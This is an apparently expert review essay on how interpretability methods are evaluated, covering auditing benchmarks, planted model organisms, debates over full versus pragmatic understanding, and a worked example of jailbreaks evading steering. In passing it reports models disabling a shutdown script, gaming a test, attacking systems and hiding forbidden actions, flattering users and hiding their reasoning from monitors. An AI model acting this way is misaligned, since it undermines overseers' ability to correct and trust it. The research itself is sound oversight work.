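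Each combination of explanation, depth and scenario has 20 models. The other two scenarios involve choosing films and deciding whether a request breaks a safety policy.

For every method, GPT-5.1 tries to guess the rule from the same ten randomly chosen cases and the model's answers to them. In the black-box baseline, it gets nothing else. Each interpretability tool adds its output on those ten cases, and the prefill method adds whatever the model writes after "yes, because" or "no, because". GPT-4.1 then applies the guessed rule to 90 new cases. The score is the share of new cases where its prediction matches the model's answer.

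Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *D* be the ten cases with their answers, *V* any explanation from the model, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. If an ideal predictor uses all the evidence, then

gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already give. If *W* adds no such information, the gain is zero, however convincing the tool's output looks. The limit is loose in other cases. A gain of five percentage points requires only about 0.007 bits, while a yes-or-no answer can carry a whole bit.

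The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods. RelP is a modified gradient method, and tree vote uses the majority prediction of randomly generated decision trees that fit the ten cases.

| Method | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefill | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
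| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE latents chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Tree vote | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When models explained themselves faithfully, prefilling did best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods beat the black-box baseline by about 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools did not reliably beat it.

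The comparison with tree vote makes the gradient results less impressive. Tree vote uses no internals and no language model, yet it beats plain gradients in two of the three columns and comes within 0.2 points of RelP in the last. It benefits from the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, the comparison shows that the baseline lost some accuracy through poor guesses about the rule, and that using the same ten cases better recovers about as much as gradients do.

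RelP's advantage is clearer in the F1 score for naming the right facts. RelP scored 78.4% with no explanation, compared with 61.6% for the ten cases alone. At depth 4 its F1 score was still 22.7 points ahead, although every method's accuracy in the table's no-explanation condition had fallen to around 60%. Knowing which four facts matter doesn't help much if ten cases are too few to work out the thresholds and how the facts combine.

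### What a model represents and what it decides

Zhong and colleagues think gradients helped when the other tools didn't because gradients track what affects the model's decision, while most of the other tools track what the model represents. A model that reads a car advertisement probably represents the brand whether or not its rule involves brands. The same distinction applies to probes.

They tested this on 80 of the car models. For each method, they computed importance scores for five of the facts, such as brand and colour, and asked what explained the variation in the scores. A score could depend on which fact it is for, so that brand, for example, scores high in every model. It could also depend on whether the fact is part of that model's rule.

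| Method | Variation explained by which fact it is | Further variation explained by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens fits the diagnosis well, since it gave similar results whatever rule the model had learned. The last row doesn't fit, because those scores depended on neither factor. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the SAE's latents don't divide up the gradient well, which is a different failure. These SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma, before it learned any of the rules, so SAEs trained on the new models might do better.

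The setup also suits gradient methods because each fact corresponds to particular words in the prompt. An auditor can add up the gradients over "BMW" to get a score for brand. If a model were favouring users who seem wealthy, no particular word would stand for wealth, and it isn't clear which gradients the auditor should add up.

To check whether it had used the tools badly, the team gave a coding agent about 25 hours and $600 of computing to improve the method. The agent tried 78 versions, and the best was one or two points more accurate than RelP but found no new source of information. Poor presentation is therefore a less likely reason for the failures, although the agent searched only within the benchmark's rules.

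*Pando*'s answer key is more detailed than *AuditBench*'s because it lists exactly which inputs the model should depend on. But it doesn't describe the mechanism inside the model. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models contain anything like a decision tree, and the models may have learned some other computation that gives nearly the same answers.

### Two ideas of a fair comparison

*AuditBench* and *Pando* both found little use for SAEs and the logit lens, but they define a fair comparison differently. *AuditBench* limits how much the auditor writes but leaves most other resource use unrestricted. One black-box tool, Petri, ran 106 different investigations of each model and saved the 50 most suspicious conversations, while the SAE tool used activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only when someone asks about Russia, those prompts may never trigger it,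 in which case even a perfect SAE would not find it.

*Pando* fixes the inputs, so no method can win by using more or better cases. This is close to what Marks calls a fair fight in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. *Pando* is a good measure of whether a tool's output adds anything to a given set of observations.

But the rule removes much of what makes auditing possible. A person who suspects that price matters would ask about the same car at two prices, which *Pando* doesn't allow. This probably hurts the black-box baseline most, since asking follow-up questions is its main strength. RelP's lead in the no-explanation and unfaithful conditions was about 10 points with only three cases, and it narrowed with more. An advantage that depends on having ten answers matters little to a company that can query its own model a million times.

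*AuditBench* is the better guide for choosing tools for an upcoming audit, provided the auditor would use them in roughly the way the study did. *Pando* gives better evidence about whether a tool reveals something that the transcript doesn't. The two studies also tested mostly different tools. *AuditBench* didn't test any method like RelP, and *Pando* didn't test activation oracles, so neither study contradicts the other's more encouraging results.

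### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

All these tests share a weakness. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of training on one subject, while natural faults develop during long and varied training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much this can matter. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after such training and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

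δⱼ = E[*h*ⱼ(after) − *h*ⱼ(before)]

The average change reflected what each model had been trained on, even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. When the team converted the change into words, a model trained on false facts about baking gave "Culinary". Steering with the change made models write text resembling their training data. An auditor with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better on the details.

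Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to whatever all its training examples have in common. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace. Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. In an earlier draft, they hadn't mixed in unrelated conversations, and white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word. After they added ten times as much unrelated data, the tools were largely ineffective when the auditor asked for the word directly.

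In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training recipes. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If how easily a quirk can be found depended only on behaviour, it should have been about equally easy to find in each of those models.

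Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the team had worked it into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise. The team also trained fresh models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. These copies showed the quirk about as often as the originals, but the oracles found it only 16.3% of the time. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the large gaps aren't just noise.

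Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy from the earlier study, was unreliable. It made the quirk much harder to find in two of eight comparisons with activation oracles, made it much easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Most of the strong results also depended on having the original model for comparison. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used SAEs to study models that misbehaved after brief training. The paper acknowledges that this is easier than auditing a model after realistic training, which is longer and broader. After such training, there may be no suitable earlier version to compare with.

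The evidence so far suggests that planted behaviours make interpretability methods look better than they are, but crude training can also make a model harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models that gave no explanations and found that the training had damaged them. Their scores for ordinary conversation were 85.7% of the original Gemma's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. When asked to explain its decision, one model gave only the yes or no.

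The team then retrained the models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, and most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*: the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had stayed closer to the original.

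This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that if tools struggle in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That follows only if the setting is easier for the tools than a real audit, and the damage may have made it harder for the logit lens. The damage also complicates the no-explanation condition, because a model that has forgotten how to hold a conversation isn't a good stand-in for one that won't explain itself. But the evidence is a correlation and doesn't establish that the logit lens would beat the baseline on undamaged models.

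Secrets aren't always easier to detect in models with better general abilities, either. Wang and colleagues also trained models to give biased medical answers and audited 163 of them. Using a white-box tool similar to the logit lens, they detected more of the bias in race-biased models that had better medical knowledge, but less in gender-biased models that were better at conversation.

Nobody can yet adjust a score for these effects, because they differ in direction and vary with the tool and the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on models made with many recipes, and matching the models on how often they show the behaviour. A method that succeeds on all of these models is less likely to depend on one recipe's side effects. But in every recipe someone still decides what to plant, and natural faults could be stored in a way that no recipe reproduces.

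Researchers sometimes find the cause of a natural fault later, and that cause can then serve as ground truth. Anthropic's team, for example, traced Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian answers to faulty training data. A collection of such cases would let researchers test methods on faults that nobody planted. It would have its own bias, since it could include only faults that someone had already explained.

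## Which standard should decide what researchers work on?

People debating research priorities often treat two separate questions as one. The first is how to tell whether an interpretability method works. The second is whether to aim for a complete understanding of a network or for whatever partial understanding helps with a problem.

A researcher's goal doesn't settle how to measure progress toward it. Someone who hopes to reverse engineer an entire language model could still measure progress with practical tasks, and someone who only wants a better lie detector could develop it on models with planted lies. People confuse the two questions because complete understanding is a long way off. Researchers who aim for it have few practical results to show, so they look for other signs of progress, while those who want results soon see little point in a score that isn't linked to practical results.

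### The 2023 critiques

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a reply to Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. He mainly objected that people could probably achieve any of these aims better without interpretability. For example, if DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he would expect ordinary prompting to have played a large part.

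Nanda's list included predicting how future models will behave. The supporting example was induction heads, attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence. They appear suddenly during training, which suggests that a model can gain abilities suddenly too. Segerie replied that people had learned this from ordinary measurements, by tracking the model's errors and testing whether it could copy random tokens. Interpretability added only that the heads appeared at the same time as the ability.

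Segerie also criticised the goal of full understanding. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. But a feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that helps people commit violence or to one that spots weapons in photographs. A model is dangerous because of abilities such as hacking, which may draw on many individually harmless features.

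Like Casper, Segerie thought people judged interpretability by a separate standard. Other researchers had recently found attacks that worked on the leading chatbots, without interpreting anything inside them. Segerie suspected that the result would have caused far more excitement if it had come from interpretability research.

Segerie's last complaint was that many of the people going into interpretability would do more good elsewhere, though he didn't want the field to close. At ARENA, an advanced training programme in AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as other hackathons.

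The prediction that simpler methods would win has held up fairly well for detecting and steering known concepts. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the best evidence against it, although Anthropic didn't compare its steering with a plain instruction. Segerie's complaint that too many people work on interpretability is harder to answer with an experiment, because even a useful field can have too many researchers.

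*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a written debate from December 2023. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, began by saying that current work was far from useful and explained little of models' performance. Greenblatt took the second point as a sign that the field was far from full understanding and probably far from usefulness. But it was hard to be confident that a new field would fail, since a method can become useful gradually as it gets more powerful.

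Inferring "probably isn't useful" from "explains little" combines the two disagreements. The inference is reasonable if usefulness depends on explaining nearly everything, but one reader guessed that most researchers in the field weren't counting on explaining that much. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports the reader's view. Anthropic could explain very little of how that model worked, but still found that the model's perfect test score was unreliable.

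### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and his expectations had changed by mid-2025. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, summarised the change as going from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". On 1 December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well.

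Much of their argument comes from what they now see as mistakes in 2024. They had taken up SAEs hoping for a readable description of any activation, and they improved SAE reconstructions without knowing how much error was acceptable. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but was never likely, and they couldn't say what a better but imperfect score meant.

A common score from that period shows the difficulty. Researchers insert an SAE's reconstruction into a language model and measure its loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token less well. They then calculate

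loss recovered = (L(zeros) − L(SAE)) / (L(zeros) − L(model))

where L(zeros) is the loss when they replace the activations with zeros. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, zeros raise it to 10.0, and the SAE raises it to 2.4. The score is 7.6/8.0, or 95%, which sounds excellent. But it is so high mainly because replacing everything with zeros does enormous damage.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that small increases in loss matter much more for a good model than for a bad one. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes the gains from far more training compute than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0 does. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

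Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, and Nanda both joined that discussion before taking opposite sides. Gao agreed that the usual score was misleadingly high and proposed also measuring whether people could fully explain when each latent is active. Nanda thought nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality. Both were dissatisfied with reconstruction scores, but Gao looked for more demanding measures of understanding, while Nanda's team turned to practical tasks.

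Their new approach still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but only for a period set in advance, which is longer in areas with slower experiments. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and researchers step back every few days to ask what they have found. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task on which the finding makes a difference, and they may choose one that suits the finding. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, with another fixed limit.

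They also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it isn't interpretability. In one of their own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a series of maths problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

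The team wants researchers to start in settings that resemble future systems, which it thinks toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and model organisms do not. Researchers who study these could easily be investigating quirks that don't exist elsewhere, so the team expects them to have an especially convincing larger goal and proxy task.

Taken literally, that advice would discourage most ground-truth validation, since nearly every testbed is a toy network or a model organism. It makes sense for people who study toy models to learn about large ones, but less sense for people who use them to find errors in a method. Geng and colleagues, for example, needed a planted circuit to discover that edited circuits could get a better faithfulness score than the true one. Nanda's team makes some allowance for this kind of work, praising the auditing game with a hidden objective as a proxy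 task that is really about understanding.

In a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda argued more bluntly against ambitious reverse engineering. He called it useless for the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where what worked was subtracting the difference between the activations on two prompts. That is a little unfair, since the SAE latents in the audit also reduced the model's mentions of testing. But years of work on SAEs hadn't produced directions that beat the simple subtraction, which matters more for deciding what to work on next.

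The announcement was less sweeping than the talk. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out reaching full understanding, and they think part of the field should keep trying. But they expect basic science to attract too many people because it's enjoyable, so they want the next researcher who chooses a project to move towards practical work.

### Do breakthroughs start from a plan?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that choosing projects by their expected impact may keep people from making important discoveries. Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it, and the same goes for Darwin and evolution. Ngo thinks most such discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and would have been less likely if scientists had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

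Ngo also worried that AI safety researchers were settling for small reductions in risk and had stopped trying to understand intelligence. He later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field, and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled. One reader objected that many people honestly believe small improvements can reduce the risk a great deal, and that nearly all progress happens that way.

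Another reader asked whether curiosity had caused the problem by driving the development of AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, but that the field put this aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve results on clear measures. He admitted that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight. If he's right, the precedent is awkward for both sides, because pursuing measurable results produced very capable systems that their developers didn't understand.

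Newton and Darwin are also examples chosen because they succeeded. For every curious person who made a discovery on that scale, many others must have spent years on questions that led nowhere, and nobody has counted them. The evidence Nanda's team gives against working without tasks is selective in the opposite direction, since it comes largely from the team's own experience with one technique.

The team's rules answer part of Ngo's objection. An exploratory project doesn't need a plan for impact at the start, and a researcher can decide to continue at the two-week mark. But the rules do require some sign of usefulness fairly soon, which neither mechanics nor evolution would have provided. The team concedes that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected work, but thinks researchers more often err by staying too long with an idea that isn't working.

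### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025) replied to the change of course the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives a personal view rather than OpenAI's. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and together they may mislead. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who switch to one often discover that they had made several false assumptions. Likewise, a complete account of a model's mechanisms could settle questions that its behaviour can't, such as whether it is only pretending to be cooperative.

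Gao's other reason is that advanced AI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. Developers who know why a safety technique works are more likely to see which changes would break it.

Gao thinks the field can also measure progress towards this goal without practical tasks. One way is to use an explanation of a feature to predict how active the feature will be on each piece of text, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still performs as well. Another is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If performance falls, the explanation is incomplete.

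On the most demanding measures that Gao knows of, every existing method scores exactly zero. That leaves plenty of room to improve, but researchers can't use these measures to tell which method is better, so they have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. Gao thinks this gives people a reason not to be strict, because a rigorous result may look no more impressive than an earlier, sloppier one. He suggests that the field give more credit for rigour.

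Interpretability research has made progress on weaker measures. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contains over 1,500 channels. The explanation didn't cover the MLPs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

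Gao's group also used a harder test. Researchers often replace everything outside a circuit with its average over prompts for the same task, and those averages still contain whatever the prompts have in common. The group instead used averages over all the model's training text, which removes much of that shared information. However, they trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 study explained an existing model. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the technique to existing models, and hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series.

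A perfect score on Gao's weaker measures would mean something, but it isn't clear what people gain from a small improvement in an imperfect score. Nanda's team had the same concern about reconstruction. Gao accepts that researchers will find flaws in these measures and have to replace them. That happens in any field, but it's a reason to check occasionally whether better scores help people do anything useful.

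One reader questioned whether the goal was possible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require dealing with all that detail, to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The reader wasn't sure why the work should count as a different programme if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from practical methods. The reader still wanted people to pursue much of it, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems in future.

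Another reader thought practical methods would reach a limit. If developers find a signal of bad behaviour and keep selecting models that don't show it, they may end up with models that hide the behaviour. Full understanding might do better because it could reveal the cause, which developers could then fix. This is plausible, but it depends on researchers reaching full understanding before the practical methods stop working.

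It's also uncertain which kind of knowledge will last. Nanda's team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and thinks much of what interpretability researchers study doesn't transfer well anyway. They mention that some topics have stayed relevant, such as superposition, in which networks pack several features or computations into the same space.

Ten months later, Cammarata (2026) argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in networks with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture. Evidently, an idea can guide research for years and still be wrong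 about its main example. But if Cammarata is right, networks are much easier to understand than most people thought, which helps Gao's case.

### Understanding 32 parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. GPT-2 small, by comparison, has more than 100 million. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC has tried hard and failed to understand one with 432.

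These models read a short list of numbers and must output the position of the second largest. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the model's accuracy, calculated from its weights. Running the model on many random lists would also give an estimate, but it wouldn't explain why the model succeeds.

The smallest example has ten parameters and reads only two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second largest is just the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether

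Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

is positive or negative. Both coefficients are positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the model is always right. In the other two, the coefficients differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the model makes mistakes only when the two numbers are very close. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate. Getting such a precise estimate by running the model would take tens of thousands of examples.

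To decide whether this amounts to full understanding, ARC adds up how much luck the explanation relies on, measured in bits. One bit is as surprising as a coin landing the way someone called it. For the ten-parameter model, the count is:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in four regions
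- 22 bits for finding that the coefficients are almost equal in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits. Some of these coincidences are unsurprising because training selects weights that work. ARC considers a model fully understood when the explanation's total does not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied, and it thinks 40 is plausibly within that limit here.

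Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as running the model on random examples, and ARC is less certain that it has a full explanation.

The 432-parameter model takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the model's 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number seen so far, and others track the largest number when one position is left out. The second quantity is useful for the task because it equals the second largest number when the position left out holds the largest. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives 9.

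Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. Many researchers would be pleased with that result. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those of the handmade one, most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC still can't estimate the trained model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. ARC would consider matching that efficiency for this model and most of the larger ones a major breakthrough, though still short of full understanding.

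This is a third standard, separate from ground-truth validation and downstream-task evaluation. The test is whether an explanation accounts for everything the model gets right and wrong. ARC trained the model in the ordinary way and has no list of the mechanisms it uses, so there is no ground truth to check an explanation against. There is also no practical need for a network that finds the second-largest number, or for a new way to measure its accuracy. A method could recover a planted circuit perfectly, or help an auditor find a hidden goal, and still leave most of a model unexplained.

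Like a practical test, ARC's comparison with random examples sets a simple baseline that a method has to beat. It could also become practical itself. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, developers are unlikely to see it by running examples, and an estimate based on the weights might be their only warning.

ARC thinks supporters of full understanding have spent too much effort on partly explaining enormous models and too little on completely explaining slightly complicated ones. This is nearly the opposite of DeepMind's advice about toy models, but the two groups disagree less than it seems because they want different things from toy models. Language models can easily find the second-largest of several numbers, so anyone who claims that fully understanding language models is feasible should be able to explain a 432-parameter network that does the same task, though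 someone who only wants to catch a model cheating doesn't need that explanation.

The gap between 32 parameters and many billions doesn't prove the goal is impossible. ARC's standard is stricter than the measures Gao hopes to improve next, and ARC expects progress to come from algorithms rather than from people studying neurons one at a time. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but isn't sure it counts as interpretability, because an algorithm might produce a correct estimate without giving a person any insight.

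### Positions in between

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit, uses tasks differently from DeepMind. Nanda and colleagues asked Lindsey to compare the two approaches. They report that Lindsey's team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour, tries many tools until it understands it, and can often then put the insight to practical use. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

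Nanda's DeepMind team opened its announcement by presenting the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a model of practical research, but later used the same audit to illustrate Lindsey's more exploratory style, so the audit's success isn't evidence that either style is better. DeepMind considers Lindsey's team unusually good at exploration and doubts that most researchers could relax the rules as safely. Choosing the task at the end of a project also makes it easier to pick one that suits the finding, though DeepMind's rules for exploratory projects allow that too.

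Jacob Steinhardt, another AI researcher, agrees with the pragmatists in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) that research has to be tied to behaviour people can measure. But he thinks they pay too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler parts. Supporters of full understanding do pay attention to this, but their approach seems to him very indirect and possibly hopeless.

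Steinhardt's alternative is to train an AI assistant to interpret models. Researchers choose a task that the assistant can do well only if it learns something about the internals of the model being studied, such as predicting what will happen after an intervention, and train it on a very large number of examples. In his group's Predictive Concept Decoders, an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to predict the model's behaviour or answer a person's question about it. People can also read the list, which gives them some way to see what the answer was based on.

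The assistant is trained on the practical task itself, so it has a clear way to improve with more data and computing power. Steinhardt hopes that a large enough assistant would understand the model completely, even if no person did. But training rewards correct predictions, and an assistant could make many of them using general knowledge of how language models behave. A fair test would compare it with an assistant that sees only the text. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can check, which would make it harder to score well by guessing. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also pass activations through something a person can read, but they are trained on reconstruction, and practical tasks are used only to evaluate them.

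In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University wants both deeper theory and more practical successes. He disputes the view that interpretability has never improved AI. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining image classifiers to design a record-breaking one, and more recently the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a family of language models. Segerie also cited the better architectures that came from induction heads, but as an example of harm, because they made AI more capable. So people who agree that research should be useful may still disagree about whether a particular result was a success.

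Potts was less positive about safety, where he could not point to a success as of August 2025. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering after an update. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of circuits or activations played no part. If his reputation depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would first pay for a huge amount of adversarial testing, and would invest in interpretability for the time when such tests start to fail.

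Something close to that situation arose the following month with Sonnet 4.5, when a behavioural test became unreliable and steering helped to reveal the problem. This weakens Potts's complaint, though one audit doesn't show that interpretability is the main source of safety. Potts also advised the field to diversify away from AI safety, partly because interpretability has value for linguistics and cognitive science. DeepMind's way of choosing projects would exclude most of that work, since it keeps only projects relevant to making advanced AI go well.

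### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic was long the company most closely associated with the goal of fully understanding models. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI that would completely reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team's priorities changed substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that models don't reveal in their written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and how training affects them, but it now describes models at several levels of detail instead of focusing mainly on breaking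 them down into components.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People want to know why, and the answer often depends on what the model was thinking at the time. Developers also need to catch such behaviour during training and use, and to predict how a change in training will affect a model.

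Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore moved away from full understanding as their main goal. Gao's post doesn't establish OpenAI's position, since Gao told a reader that it didn't necessarily represent the views of OpenAI's interpretability team. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's decisions are weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible, because a company with urgent problems has good reason to put them first even if a slower programme would eventually succeed.

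Research on the basic structure of networks continues, and some of it now includes practical tests. In November 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether those neurons were useful. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These results give people a reason to care whether the claim about structure is true, though they don't prove it.

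In 2023, Segerie thought that the first AI systems as capable as people would have to write out much of their reasoning, and that reading it would be far easier than examining activations. He urged developers to keep that reasoning in plain English. Another of Lindsey's reasons bears on this argument. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

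If models write down less of their reasoning over time, the results of downstream-task evaluation will change even if interpretability methods don't improve. A method that reads activations may do worse than one that reads written reasoning on today's models but better on later ones. Researchers who use practical tasks to choose their projects should therefore repeat old comparisons on new models, and also test on problems that current models solve without showing their work.

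## What should a paper have to show before its claims are accepted?

Reviewers can judge a paper without deciding which kind of interpretability research matters most. They need to know what the paper claims and whether the evidence supports it. Interpretability papers mostly make three kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

- A claim about a mechanism is about how a particular model does something. It needs experiments that could have gone against the proposed mechanism, preferably ones where rival explanations predict a different result. One model is enough, and the finding doesn't have to be useful.
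- A claim about a method is that the method finds mechanisms reliably. It needs many systems with known answers, some of them realistic, and controls such as random networks. One convincing explanation isn't enough, because the researchers may have picked their best.
- A claim about usefulness is that a tool helps with some job. It needs a fair comparison with the best simple alternatives. The explanation behind the tool can be false.

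People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

### A useful tool with a false explanation

Suppose a chatbot refuses a request whenever *x* + *y* > 1, where *x* measures how harmful the request looks and *y* measures how strongly it suggests the user is a child. Researchers who don't know this rule want to stop jailbreaks. All their test requests come from adults, so *y* is always 0.

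They steer the model with thousands of SAE latents, one at a time. The latent that blocks the most jailbreaks without blocking harmless requests happens to be the one for *y*. Steering with it adds 0.8 to *y*:

| Request | *x* | Total before steering | Total after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 (refuses) | 2.3 (refuses) |
| Harmful, disguised by a jailbreak | 0.4 | 0.4 (complies) | 1.2 (refuses) |
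| Harmless | 0 | 0 (complies) | 0.8 (complies) |

Suppose researchers steer a model with a single latent. On new requests, steering blocks more jailbreaks than an instruction to refuse anything harmful, and it still lets harmless requests through. This shows that steering is useful. But if the researchers name the latent the "refusal feature", readers will conclude that the model normally uses it to determine whether to refuse, which the experiment didn't test.

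That conclusion is false. When the model refused the openly harmful requests without steering, *y* was 0 and the total came entirely from *x*. The researchers could have found this out by holding *y* at 0 during those requests, because the total would have stayed at 1.5 and the model would have kept refusing. A developer who relied on the explanation and monitored *y* to see whether the model had noticed a harmful request would never get a signal from an adult's request. A better disguise that lowered *x* to 0.1 would also get past the steering, because the total would be only 0.9.

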